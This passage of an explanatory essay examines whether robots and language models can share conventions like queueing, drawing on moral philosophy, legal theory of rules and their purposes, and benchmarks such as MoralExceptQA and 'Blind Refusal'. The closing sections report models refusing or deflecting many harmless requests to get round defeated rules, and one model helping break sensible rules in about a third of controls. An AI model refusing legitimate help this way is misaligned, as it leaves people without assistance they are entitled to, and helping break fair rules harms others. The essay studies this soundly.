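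Semler replies that beliefs, desires and intentions don't have to be conscious. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either. If a robot believed that helping a stranger was right and wanted to do what was right, it would help the stranger for a moral reason. Purves and his colleagues also argue that moral judgement can't be codified. Semler responds that a machine needn't deliberate by following a rulebook.

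This shows at most that a machine *could* act for moral reasons. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) goes on to argue that existing systems, including large language models, don't, because they have no mental states on either of two leading theories of mental states. So she and Purves's group disagree about whether machines could ever act for moral reasons, but they hardly disagree about the machines of early 2025.

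The shopkeeper is the more useful of the two examples for thinking about a queue. His customers know the price, rely on it and would complain if he raised it for a child. He shares the convention of fixed prices with them as fully as a shopkeeper who loves honesty does. His motive affects how much credit he deserves and what he would do if cheating became profitable, so customers who care about the future have a practical reason to care about it. But that reason concerns only his reliability, and they would be satisfied if a strict inspector kept him honest. The soldiers seem different because killing someone for a bad reason is much worse than selling them bread for one.

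### Adam's father and the app

Robert Sparrow thinks the trouble with moral machines lies in the nature of ethics, not in the details of computing. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow 2021) describes a man named Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors go to great lengths, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide, so he consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well.

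Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, but Adam seems shallow. Anybody could do Brian's sum for him, because the same considerations apply to everyone who does it. But Adam's dilemma is his own. If he later regrets the decision, he will regret what he did, and having had the best advice available won't comfort him.

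Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Anyone can explain a theory of ethics to Adam, but he would learn more from someone who had sat beside a dying parent and had to choose. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks engineers could build only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

Semler's example of the refugee partly answers this. If people can understand the importance of experiences they haven't had, the app's lack of a father doesn't prove that it has misunderstood Adam's situation. But Sparrow could accept that and still say that the app's advice lacks authority, just as a clever student's advice might. Adam's case is also better evidence that a person shouldn't hand over such a decision than that a machine couldn't face one of its own.

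Most conventions are closer to Charles's car than to Adam's father. A visitor who asks a local whether people queue at this bar isn't shallow, and it makes no difference whether the local has suffered. One of the main advantages of a convention is that you can get the relevant facts from anyone who knows them. Sparrow's argument applies better to some exceptions. Suppose you have waited two hours and a man behind you says he feels ill. Whether to give him your place is a question for you, and you would be missing something if you let an app decide. But you and a robot in the same line could still have a convention in common, even though you can't delegate this decision well.

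### Who may complain to whom

Answerability is central to Margaret Gilbert's account of convention. Lewis built conventions from each person's own preferences and expectations, whereas Gilbert builds them from a *joint commitment*. People form a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to commit themselves together, and none of them can cancel it alone. On her view, the townspeople have a convention of queueing if they are jointly committed to accepting, as a body, that people queue here.

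Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, puts the same notion at the core of shared action. Suppose Marta and José are walking together and José simply stops. Marta can demand that he keep going, and can rebuke him if he doesn't. A stranger might think José rude but has no standing to rebuke him, because José owes it to Marta to keep walking. For Gilbert, Marta's standing to demand, her standing to rebuke and José's obligation are one relation described in different ways. On this account, each person in the queue owes the others their turn and can call back someone who pushes in.

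Gilbert doesn't treat this kind of owing as a moral requirement in itself. The parties to a convention needn't be "moralisers", and joining one doesn't take much deliberation. On her account, people must stand in a demanding relation to one another but don't need to understand much, so the tourist at the baker's could be a full party to the queue.

Marmor (1996), in *On convention*, objects that joint acceptance doesn't distinguish conventions from many other rules that people follow, and doesn't explain what reason anyone has to follow a convention. The second objection is serious for moral conventions. If a group jointly accepted a cruel custom, its members could rebuke each other for neglecting it, even though they would have good reason to neglect it. Gilbert explains who may complain, but we still need a principle such as fairness to explain when the complaint deserves moral weight.

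### Robots as partners

Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, thinks that a person and a robot could owe each other a turn. He imagines Anita and Arnold building a house together. Arnold turns up late without his safety gloves, and Anita is entitled to criticise him. Suppose Anita turned out to be a philosophical zombie, who behaves just like a human being but has no experiences. Löhr thinks that she would still be entitled to expect Arnold on time, and that so would a robot that behaved the same way. We criticise partners to tell them what we need from them if we are to go on cooperating, and we praise them to encourage them. If criticism and praise serve the same purposes with a robot, he argues, we use them correctly, and in using them we presuppose that the robot has duties and entitlements.

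The argument depends on the assumption that the function of such words determines when we use them correctly, which Löhr calls only "not implausible". Shouting at a printer can serve a function too, if only for the person shouting, but Löhr's robots must assess whether a criticism is justified, change what they do in response, criticise their human partners, and be able to refuse to cooperate.

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, is more sceptical. When two men lift a piano onto a truck, each lifts his end only because the other is lifting too, each aims to get the piano onto the truck, and both know all this. Two robots, or a robot and a man, could adjust to each other just as much while lifting it. Miller calls the robots' contributions "doings", because a robot has a programmed function rather than an aim. He accepts that robots might fill simple organisational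 roles, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. But he denies that they can fill roles defined by moral rights and duties, because existing robots can't recognise a right or a duty, or act for the sake of one. They might comply with a rule against killing, but not because they see it as a moral rule.

A place in a queue comes with rights and duties, so by Miller's standard a robot in line would only be doing something that resembles queueing. But this standard requires the robot to act *for the sake of* the duty, as Kant required of the shopkeeper, and the shopkeeper had rights and duties in his shop whatever his motives. Miller's better point is that a party to a practice has to recognise what others are entitled to. A robot that tracked only the positions of bodies wouldn't do this, and Löhr would agree, since such a robot couldn't tell a fair complaint from an unfair one.

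### Conformance and commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that behaving as a norm requires is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible under it. We hold people responsible for breaking norms, so the behaviour isn't necessary. Nor is it enough, because it must also come from the agent in the right way, which he thinks takes a commitment to the norm.

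| | Waits their turn | Pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to taking turns** | Deserves praise | Deserves blame, unless there is an excuse |
| **Not committed** | Merely conforms | Isn't competent, so isn't accountable |

The first half of the argument shows only that *perfect* behaviour is unnecessary, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that an agent must conform to some degree. His "mere conformance" also differs from Ferreira's "mere conformity". A girl who does not know why people queue can still be wholly committed to waiting her turn. Fleig-Goldstein follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami in holding that a committed person is at least ready to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better.

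He doubts that anyone will soon be able to read a machine's beliefs from its inner workings, so he looks for a sign of commitment in its behaviour. He proposes *meta-reflection*, the capacity to change how you think when your resources change, so that you keep doing as well as they allow. Suppose a robot normally uses its camera to see who arrived before it, and the lens fogs up. If it had only a habit, it might stand behind the nearest blurred shape, but if it had a meta-reflective capacity for taking turns, it would find another way to work out its place, perhaps by asking who was last. The more such handicaps it can cope with, the stronger its commitment.

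But the capacity is always relative to an aim, and several aims can fit the same behaviour. A robot built to avoid complaints would also ask who was last. To find out which aim it had, someone would have to test it in a situation where the two aims would lead to different behaviour, such as with a customer too shy to object.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks this requirement is too strong. Gogoshin starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that a responsible agent is one who can meet the demands we express in praise, blame and resentment, and then asks what we are responding to when we express them. We can't see other people's motives. We seldom ask why someone did the right thing, and people who explain themselves often invent the reason afterwards. Praise and blame teach children to behave well by attaching pleasure or pain to what they do, and the behaviour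 usually continues after the reward stops. Gogoshin concludes that our practices require only the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms demand. A robot with that capacity would be morally responsible and belong to the moral community, and a stricter standard would probably exclude many people who belong to it now.

The argument depends on engineers being able to build such a robot, which Gogoshin leaves to others to settle. Gogoshin also infers too quickly what we care about from what we can observe. In one of Gogoshin's own examples, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents him when he learns why. The friend would have forgiven him at once if he had been in a car accident. People rarely ask for reasons until somebody misbehaves. Nobody in a queue will question the robot's motives while it waits its turn,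 so conforming may be enough for it to pass as one of the customers. When it first makes a mistake, they will find out whether it can account for what it did.

Gogoshin admits that robots can't feel guilt, so a person who blames one may be left unsatisfied, and that blaming the robot may shield the people who built it. One reply is that an agent can be blameworthy even if there is no point in actively blaming it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, gives engineers a practical reason to care about blame anyway. Military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones must be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. A robot blamed for jumping a queue usually just needs to step back, which it can do without remorse. But few people would accept an apology for a death from something that couldn't regret the death. Semler likewise thinks that an unconscious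 moral agent would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community.

Of the three demands, answerability is the one involved in fully sharing a convention, because people who fully share a convention hold each other to account. Acting for the right reason mostly affects how much credit someone deserves. Understanding is harder to place, because being answerable requires some of it. A robot that gave way to every complaint would lose its place in line to anyone willing to lie about who came first. It only needs to remember the order in which people arrived to deal with those lies. But if a customer says that she phoned at noon and should go before those who walked in later, the robot can't judge her complaint without some idea of what the queue is for. A small child in that position turns to an adult, and the robot could ask the other people in line, provided that some of them understand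 the queue's purpose.

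## Can the circumstances be stated without the purpose of the rule?

A robot with a complete list of when to queue and when not to wouldn't need to ask the other customers or know why they queue. But it isn't obvious that anyone could write such a list without mentioning what the queue is for. Legal philosophers have argued about the same problem since 1958, mostly using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

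### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, where anyone who knows the language can apply the rule, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where a judge must decide on other grounds.

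The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it ugly and cite the rule against vehicles. The truck belongs in the core if anything does, yet it is hard to believe that the rule settles the matter. Fuller thought an ordinary car seems an easy case only because we see at once that it would defeat any likely purpose of the rule, whether that is quiet or the safety of pedestrians.

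He also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A policeman arrests a passenger who has nodded off in his seat at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The policeman also arrests a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, but most people would say the rule was meant for the man with the blanket.

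These examples show that applying a rule's words while ignoring its purpose can give silly results. The words still give a result, since the passenger certainly was asleep, so a robot could follow them without any idea of their purpose. Its designer could add exceptions for war memorials and passengers with tickets but, as particularists predicted, would never finish. Fuller's examples suggest why. A rule's purpose determines what counts as an exception, and there is no limit to the ways a case can fit the words but have nothing to do with the purpose.

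But the purpose doesn't always settle the matter either. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart pointed out that people who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether they would give up some of that quiet for a child with an electric toy car. When the child arrives they have to choose, and their choice makes their aim more definite. The same problem arises when the bakery starts taking orders by telephone. Its customers agree that the queue is there to be fair, but they have never had to decide whether fairness depends on who asked first or on who has stood there longest, so a robot that understood the queue as well as they do wouldn't know either.

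### Hedged principles

In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), Pekka Väyrynen tries to cover the exceptions to a moral principle without listing them. He argues that whenever a feature counts for or against an act, something explains why, and he calls this the feature's normative basis. A hedged principle holds, roughly, that the feature counts provided that the conditions in that explanation are met. A hedged principle for queues might be that arriving first gives you a claim to be served first, provided that the people present are relying on turns to share out a service. At the bar nobody relies on turns, so arriving first gives you no claim. It also gives you none at the baker's if a fire alarm goes off, because there is no longer any service to share out.

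Väyrynen's proviso has content, unlike "this counts except when it doesn't," which is true of everything. The proviso depends on a particular explanation, which can be wrong. The boy who thinks that people line up to please the shopkeeper, for example, would attach the wrong proviso.

The hedge covers only cases where a reason lapses. Another principle must explain why the choking child's need outweighs the claims of the others at the pharmacy, who are still relying on turns. The hedge is also little help to a robot that can't tell whether people are relying on turns. Väyrynen has replaced an endless list with one clause, but that clause includes the rule's purpose.

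### Following a rule where its purpose fails

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that rules are useful partly because they sometimes apply where their purpose doesn't. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy the customers. The ban keeps out some dogs that would have slept under the table and lets in some people who are more annoying than a dog would be. If a waiter ignored the ban whenever a dog looked well behaved, the ban would make no difference to what he did, because he would be deciding each time who was likely to annoy the customers. A rule changes what people do only if they follow it in at least some cases where its purpose alone would give them reason to do otherwise.

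Schauer thinks the benefits of this often outweigh the drawbacks. The waiter may be in a hurry, or fond of dogs, or a poor judge of them, and customers who are afraid of dogs want to know in advance what they will find. His argument is about people, but it seems to apply more strongly to a machine that is poor at judging the purposes of rules.

Suppose a robot joins a queue 1,000 times, and on 20 of those occasions an emergency justifies going to the front. A robot that always waits gets those 20 wrong. A second robot considers each time whether the purpose of the queue requires it to wait, and judges correctly 95% of the time, both in emergencies and on ordinary days. It gets 19 of the 20 emergencies right, but it also pushes in without good reason on 49 of the other 980 occasions, so it makes 50 mistakes in all. It would have to be right more than 98% of the time to make fewer mistakes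 than the robot that always waits.

This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If waiting through an emergency is *k* times as bad as pushing in without good reason, the rule-follower does 20*k* units of harm and the robot that uses its judgement does *k* + 49. The second robot does less harm whenever *k* is above 49/19, or about 2.6. So Schauer's argument is strong for a robot that fetches bread but weak for one that fetches asthma inhalers. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) treats this as a basic tension in designing such agents, which have to respect norms but also depart from them when following them blindly would lead to worse results.

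A designer can avoid part of the dilemma by having the robot wait except in a few easily recognised emergencies, and ask a person about anything else. But Schauer's argument assumes that whoever wrote the rule understood its purpose well enough for the rule to be right most of the time, so the robot can do without that understanding only because someone else had it.

### When people accept queue-jumping

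In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied how ordinary people decide when someone may skip a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one of three queues, with 12 scenarios for a deli, 7 for a bathroom and 6 for airport security. The deli scenarios include a man eating soup who has dropped his spoon and wants another, and a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. The airport scenarios include a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes and one whose flight leaves in three hours.

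Participants judged, yes or no, whether the person could skip the line. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how skipping would affect the person doing it, the first, middle and last people waiting, and the line as a whole. They then said how much better or worse off people would be if *everyone* in that situation skipped the line.

People didn't simply apply the rule "don't cut in line", or nearly all of them would have rejected every case. Awad and colleagues considered a slightly better rule, that you may skip the line only if you don't want the main service. They took the main service to be buying something at the deli, using the toilet in the bathroom and getting through security at the airport. This rule would explain why the man can ask for a spoon, but not why the share of people who said yes varied by degrees, because it makes each scenario either acceptable or unacceptable. Adding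 a condition about whether the person has already waited doesn't complete the rule either. It wouldn't distinguish the diabetic from an ordinary customer who wants a sandwich, since both want the main service and neither has waited.

Awad and colleagues infer that their participants weren't using a simple rule. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the degrees of acceptance come from averaging over many people. If 60% of participants accept a case, each of them may be applying a simple rule, and 60% may have a rule that allows it.

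The rating about everybody doing the same was the one most strongly related to the verdicts. Awad and colleagues call this way of thinking *universalisation* and treat it as a kind of imagined agreement. If everyone could have the same freedom without trouble, nobody who uses it is claiming a special privilege. Fetching a dropped spoon easily passes this test, but ordering a sandwich from the front does not. The correlation doesn't prove that people reached their verdicts in this way, because the same participants gave both answers, and those who already disapproved of a case may have rated its consequences as worse. The order of the questions made no detectable difference to the verdicts, but that doesn't exclude this possibility.

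*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a version of the study with 403 participants and a fourth queue, in a classroom. The researchers chose scenarios that varied in how long the person would delay the line, how badly off the person would be if refused, and whether skipping would violate the function of the line. For example, a customer who had waited and paid for an apple that turned out to be rotten had already done what the queue requires. "Rotten apple" and "dropped spoon" would be separate entries on a list of circumstances. The researchers needed to know what a queue is for to see the connection, which is that both customers have already had their turn.

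### Rules, outcomes and imagined agreements

The queue study didn't directly test whether people think about agreement or just about good and bad results. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two with an odder case about property. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants saw one version, with either an offer of between $100 and $1 million or a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. They judged whether it would be acceptable for Hank to do each of ten kinds of damage, and said how much he would then owe the neighbour. Another 100 people said how much money it would take for someone to agree to each kind of damage.

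The models that Levine and colleagues compared make different predictions about these answers.

| How people might decide | When Hank may accept | What he owes the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule: never touch other people's property | Never | No prediction |
| Lenient rule: more damage is a worse violation | More often for small damage, whatever the offer | No prediction |
| Outcome: the total benefit must exceed the harm | More often for large offers and small damage | Any amount, or half if money matters less to the rich |
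| Preference: Hank cares somewhat about his neighbour | As for outcomes | The cost of the damage, or the whole offer if the damage costs more |
| Hypothetical agreement: the two would strike a deal | As for outcomes | Half the offer, the cost of the damage, or the whole offer |

Both the size of the offer and the damage affected the verdicts. In a regression on the log odds of saying yes, the coefficient was 0.136 for the logarithm of the offer and −0.212 for the logarithm of the compensation people would demand. Neither rule predicts an effect of the offer. The other three models all predict this pattern, so Levine and colleagues also used the payments to distinguish between them. They conclude that people sometimes decide by imagining what the parties would agree to. They acknowledge that a mixture of the outcome and preference models would predict the same payments, and they examined that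 possibility in a later experiment.

Many people did behave like strict rule-followers. Levine and colleagues found that 59.7% of participants judged every case they saw to be unacceptable, and acceptance rarely rose above half except when Hank's son was in danger. Schauer might find this encouraging, since a community can contain many people who never make exceptions and others who make them thoughtfully.

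A robot could deal with a case that isn't on any list by imagining what people would agree to. At the airport, it could estimate how bad a few minutes' delay would be for each person waiting and how bad a missed flight would be for the traveller, and then judge whether they would let him through. But it would need to know what the people in line care about, which is a large part of knowing why they queue.

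### Putting the context into the norm

Engineers have tried to write the circumstances down. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Lining up for coffee is therefore a norm, but putting milk in coffee isn't, because people don't demand that others do it.

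They write a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where 𝔻 is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the community demands action A in context C. A value of 0 means the action is forbidden, 0.5 means it is optional and 1 means it is required. Queueing might be 0.9 at the baker's and 0.5 at the bar. A range around the number can show how uncertain the agent is about the value. When two norms conflict, the agent breaks the one with the weaker demand.

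This notation leaves out the reasons people queue, so it is a good test of how much a list can do without them. It represents scope directly, and Malle and colleagues have some evidence that people also think of norms as tied to particular contexts. When they asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. Exceptions are harder to represent. If "help people in need" has a stronger demand than "wait your turn", it overrides waiting for a customer with a headache as well as for a choking child, unless somebody has written separate contexts for mild and serious need.

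The agent must also recognise which context it is in. It might gather enough clues to decide that it is probably in a bar, or it might react to individual features, such as a line of people, without classifying the scene. Malle and colleagues thought that machines in 2019 could not recognise the relations between people that define a context. They also warned of a "computational explosion" if an agent compared every action it considered with every norm it had, and suggested limiting a robot to one kind of place, such as a nursing home.

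*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, presents JUNO, a system built for a simulated smart home. JUNO keeps the list short by giving each context only its differences from a default. When a *guard formula* such as "it is night" is true, JUNO changes some of the values and facts it uses. By default, being able to see is worth 10 and using electricity is worth −1, so turning on the lights in the evening is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The daytime context adds the fact that people can already see, so the lights would only waste electricity. The night context reduces the value of seeing to 0, so the lights stay off then too.

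JUNO derives what to do from a stated purpose, that people should be able to see, rather than from a rule such as "lights on in the evening". An explicit program can therefore represent the purpose of a rule as well as the circumstances. But the designer then has to list what serves the purpose. If the program includes only daylight and electric light as ways to see, it will turn on the lights even when a bright streetlamp already lights the room.

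What JUNO does depends on both the context and how a designer chooses to make it reason about that context. If it adds up benefits, it turns on a games console to quiet noisy children so that a parent can watch television. If it follows a Kantian rule against using people only as a means, it doesn't, because the children gain nothing from the parent's programme. Under the same rule, it will turn on the console if the parent is wrapping the children's Christmas presents, because they benefit from that.

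A designer can check such explicit encodings. Dennis and colleagues used a program to examine every possible combination and sequence of contexts, and proved that JUNO would always try to evacuate the house in a fire. To avoid contradictions, though, they require that contexts which can occur together never give the same thing different values. Suppose pushing in has a value of −10 by default, 0 in an emergency and −50 at airport security. A traveller can fall ill at security, so the designer would have to decide in advance what should happen then. Many exceptions are conflicts of this kind, and Dennis and colleagues leave open how a machine might resolve them itself.

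### The spirit of a norm

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that neither lists nor examples of behaviour are enough. They define the "spirit" of a norm as the unstated assumptions about its purpose and limits that competent people rely on when something unexpected happens. Someone who keeps waiting in line at a grocery store after the fire alarm goes off has misunderstood the limits of the norm. A shopper who brings twelve enormous cases of bottles to the checkout for twelve items or fewer has followed the letter of the rule but annoyed everyone behind them.

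Context and norm also affect each other. Two adults telling crude jokes should stop when they walk into a primary school, but perhaps not if they are repairing it during the summer holidays. "In a school" is a rough substitute for "where children can hear". A designer who knew the rule's purpose could write the second condition, but a machine given only the first could not tell that it was imprecise.

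It is difficult for a machine to learn the spirit of a rule by watching people. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. Both behaviors are common, but only standing in line follows a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because when everyone obeys them, the forbidden act never occurs. Arnold and Scheutz make the same objection to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the rewards that would explain people's behavior. If nobody ever cuts in line, the program can't determine whether doing so is wrong or merely unrewarding. A robot that has never seen anyone push a stranger out of the way of a truck may also have no reason to do it.

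Arnold and Scheutz are also doubtful about human ratings, and ask whether teaching "wait for your turn" would take a hundred rated examples, a thousand or more. The question is fair, but asking it doesn't show that the number is too large. Children learn the spirit of queueing from a limited number of examples, and researchers have since tested whether language models can judge when to break a rule. Arnold and Scheutz propose combining learning from data with explicit concepts and reasoning by analogy, so that a robot can recognise paying for goods at a counter, at a self-service machine or at a table outside the shop as the same norm. They argue for this combination but give no experiment that shows it working.

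*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify its actions. This is useful when a customer asks why a robot is standing in line, but less useful during a fire alarm, when "people queue here" is still true but is no reason to stay.

### Twenty circumstances

Listing circumstances without any structure takes a lot of work. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts can affect whether someone may skip a queue, such as whether they have already paid, whether they are ill and whether the shop is about to close. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A computer can easily store a verdict for each, but somebody has to supply the verdicts. A person who judged one a minute for eight hours every day would need about six years, and each further fact would double the work.

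The list becomes much shorter if the facts matter only through a few intermediate questions. We can borrow three from the queue study: whether the person would delay the others for long, whether waiting would leave the person badly off, and whether skipping would defeat the function of the line. Suppose seven of the facts bear on the delay, seven on the person's need, and the remaining six on the function.

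| What the table settles | Yes-or-no inputs | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Would it cause a long delay? | 7 | 128 |
| Would the person be badly off if they waited? | 7 | 128 |
| Would it defeat the function of the line? | 6 | 64 |
| May they skip the line, given those three answers? | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **328** |

The same 20 facts now need 328 rows instead of more than a million. Awad and colleagues model their participants' judgements in a similar way. They start from *CP-nets*, diagrams that record which facts a preference depends on, such as a preference for red wine over white if the meal includes meat. They then add a middle layer for people's evaluations of a scenario. The facts affect these evaluations, and both affect the verdict. In the 2024 version of the study, they report that a model of this kind predicted people's judgements better than standard machine-learning methods did.

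The reduction to 328 rows depends on having the right intermediate questions, which come from the purpose of the queue. A designer who knows that purpose can write the rows, and a robot can then use them without knowing the purpose. Suppose the bakery starts taking telephone orders, which adds a twenty-first fact. The unstructured list doubles to 2,097,152 rows. If the new fact bears on the function of the line, the structured list grows only from 328 rows to 392. But someone has to recognize that it does and decide whether a customer who called at noon has been waiting since noon, and the robot can't get either answer from the rows it already has.

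## What language models do when the reason for a rule lapses

A language model learns from human writing, which contains both the rules people follow and their arguments about what the rules are for, and it could pick up either. To find out which it has learnt, researchers can describe a case where the usual reason for a rule no longer holds and see whether the model still applies the rule.

### A rule invented for a summer camp

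In 2022 *When to Make Exceptions* turned experiments on people into a test for language models, called MoralExceptQA. Of its 148 short stories, 66 are about jumping a queue, 54 are about Hank and his neighbour's property, and 28 are about a rule the researchers made up. In these, a summer camp bans "cannonballing" (jumping into the pool curled up in a ball), either because splashes would ruin the art that children are making nearby or because the noise would distract them. The model has to predict whether most people would let a particular child jump.

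The invented rule is the most useful part of the test, because its exceptions can't have appeared in a model's training data. In one case, a girl is so small that her jump makes a big splash but no loud sound. When the ban on jumping was meant to protect the art, only 32% of the people asked would let her jump. If the ban had been meant to keep the art tent quiet, her jump wouldn't have defeated its purpose.

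The models of the time did badly. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, matched the majority in 64% of the stories, while answering "no" every time would have scored 61%. In almost all of its mistakes, it failed to allow an exception that most people allowed. In 79% of its explanations, it cited the rule and left out the new facts. For example, it would forbid a jump even on a day with no art class. When the researchers asked it separately about the purpose of the rule, it was right 40% of the time, against 37% for random guessing.

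InstructGPT did better when the researchers first asked it a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose. On the queue stories, its score rose from 42 to 62, on a scale where always answering "no" scores 33. On the property stories, the questions made almost no difference. So the model could make some use of a rule's purpose when prompted to consider it, but it rarely did so otherwise.

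Models in 2026 often discuss the special facts of a case without such help. The newer tests therefore measure more, including whether the discussion affects what the models do.

### Helping people get round bad rules

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested what models do when a user wants help breaking a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. They defined 34 ways a rule can lose its claim to obedience and grouped them into four families. A fifth family, the control, consists of good rules that the user should obey. They combined the families with 19 kinds of authority, from governments and landlords to sports clubs, and ended up with 1,290 cases. The examples below come from their definitions, except the control example, which is ours.

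| Family | Example | Responses that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the rule is fair and applies | A driver wants to get round a sensible speed limit | 4.2% |
| The authority has no right to make the rule | A flight attendant invents a policy and orders a passenger to delete photos | 32.9% |
| The rule itself is bad or pointless | A town makes residents sort recycling into five types, then sends it all to one landfill | Between 22.7% and 32.9% |
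| The rule is fine but the enforcement is unfair | Officials fine one street vendor and ignore the others on the block | Between 22.7% and 32.9% |
| The rule is fine but this person has a good reason to break it | A traveller climbs through a friend's window to fetch a passport for a flight in two hours | 22.7% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the cases as informal requests of 50 to 200 words. In each one the user asks how to break the rule rather than how to complain or appeal, because a model could help with a complaint or an appeal without taking a position on the rule. Automated checks removed cases where the facts didn't establish that the rule was defeated, where a moderate observer might defend the rule, or where the user wanted to forge something. Two human reviewers then reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and passed 98%.

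Pattison and colleagues sent the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the responses without being told which model had written them. A response counted as helping only if it gave advice the user could act on. Models helped in 24.6% of the cases where the rule was defeated. In the rest, they refused or deflected, for example by offering sympathy or suggesting a lawyer.

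The models therefore distinguished bad rules from good ones to some extent, but usually didn't help people break either kind, possibly because helping someone break a rule can be dangerous even when the rule is a bad one. An automated check found that 57.4% of the defeated-rule cases called for knowledge that someone else could use to do harm, such as how to get past a security system. In the remaining cases, models helped 40.4% of the time, compared with about 7% for similar controls. Danger therefore explains part of the refusal, but models still turned down about three in five requests that the check hadn't flagged.

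The companies' models differed a lot. Five configurations of GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the defeated-rule cases. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of them, but also with 33.5% of the controls. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok doesn't distinguish just rules from unjust ones and is simply more permissive. That conclusion is too strong, because Grok's two rates differ by 24.5 percentage points, more than the average difference of about 20. But Grok was less than twice as likely to help in a defeated-rule case as in a control, while the models as a whole were nearly six times as likely. Pattison and colleagues thought that Gemini and Claude did best, though neither combined a high rate of help in defeated-rule cases with a low rate in controls.

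Models helped least in the last family, where the rule is valid but the user has a good reason to break it. These are exceptions in the same sense as the choking child at the pharmacy. One definition adapts Hart's park example, with a parent who wants to bring a child's motorised wheelchair past a sign that forbids vehicles. Other definitions are less convincing. In one, a driver speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, and a model would be right to refuse to help him. The checks should have removed cases like that, but if some got through, a few of the refusals in this family were correct.

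It is also hard to tell when a rule has lost its purpose. Pattison and colleagues define an obsolete rule with the example of a ban on satellite dishes, written when dishes were six feet wide and now applied to one the size of a laptop. But their instructions for checking the cases give almost the same example as one to reject, because neighbours may object to a dish of any size. The two passages disagree about what the ban was for, so a model that hesitated over such a case would have the same difficulty as the researchers testing it.

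### Failing to see the reason, or seeing it and refusing

A model might refuse because it hasn't noticed that the rule has lost its force, or it might notice and refuse anyway. Lazar gives terms for this difference in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute. He defines *normative competence* as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. The *analytical* part is knowing which reasons apply and which actions they support, and the *practical* part is being disposed to act accordingly. A person can have one without the other. An economist who can explain why queues are fair but would push in if her employer weren't watching has only the analytical part. Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim while believing it is wrong, comes closer to having only the practical part.

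Pattison and colleagues also recorded whether each response *engaged* with the reason against the rule, meaning that it considered whether the rule should still be followed. Responses engaged in 57.5% of the defeated-rule cases and 4.5% of the controls. Among the responses that didn't help, 56.5% engaged.

| Defeated-rule cases | Helped | Didn't help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Considered whether the rule deserved obedience** | 14.9% | 42.6% | 57.5% |
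| **Didn't consider it** | 9.7% | 32.8% | 42.5% |
| **Total** | 24.6% | 75.4% | 100% |

Models helped in 26% of the responses that considered the question (14.9 out of 57.5) and in 23% of those that didn't (9.7 out of 42.5), so thinking about the reason hardly changed the outcome. These figures combine all the models, though, and the connection could be stronger within a single model, since a permissive model may help without discussing the rule.

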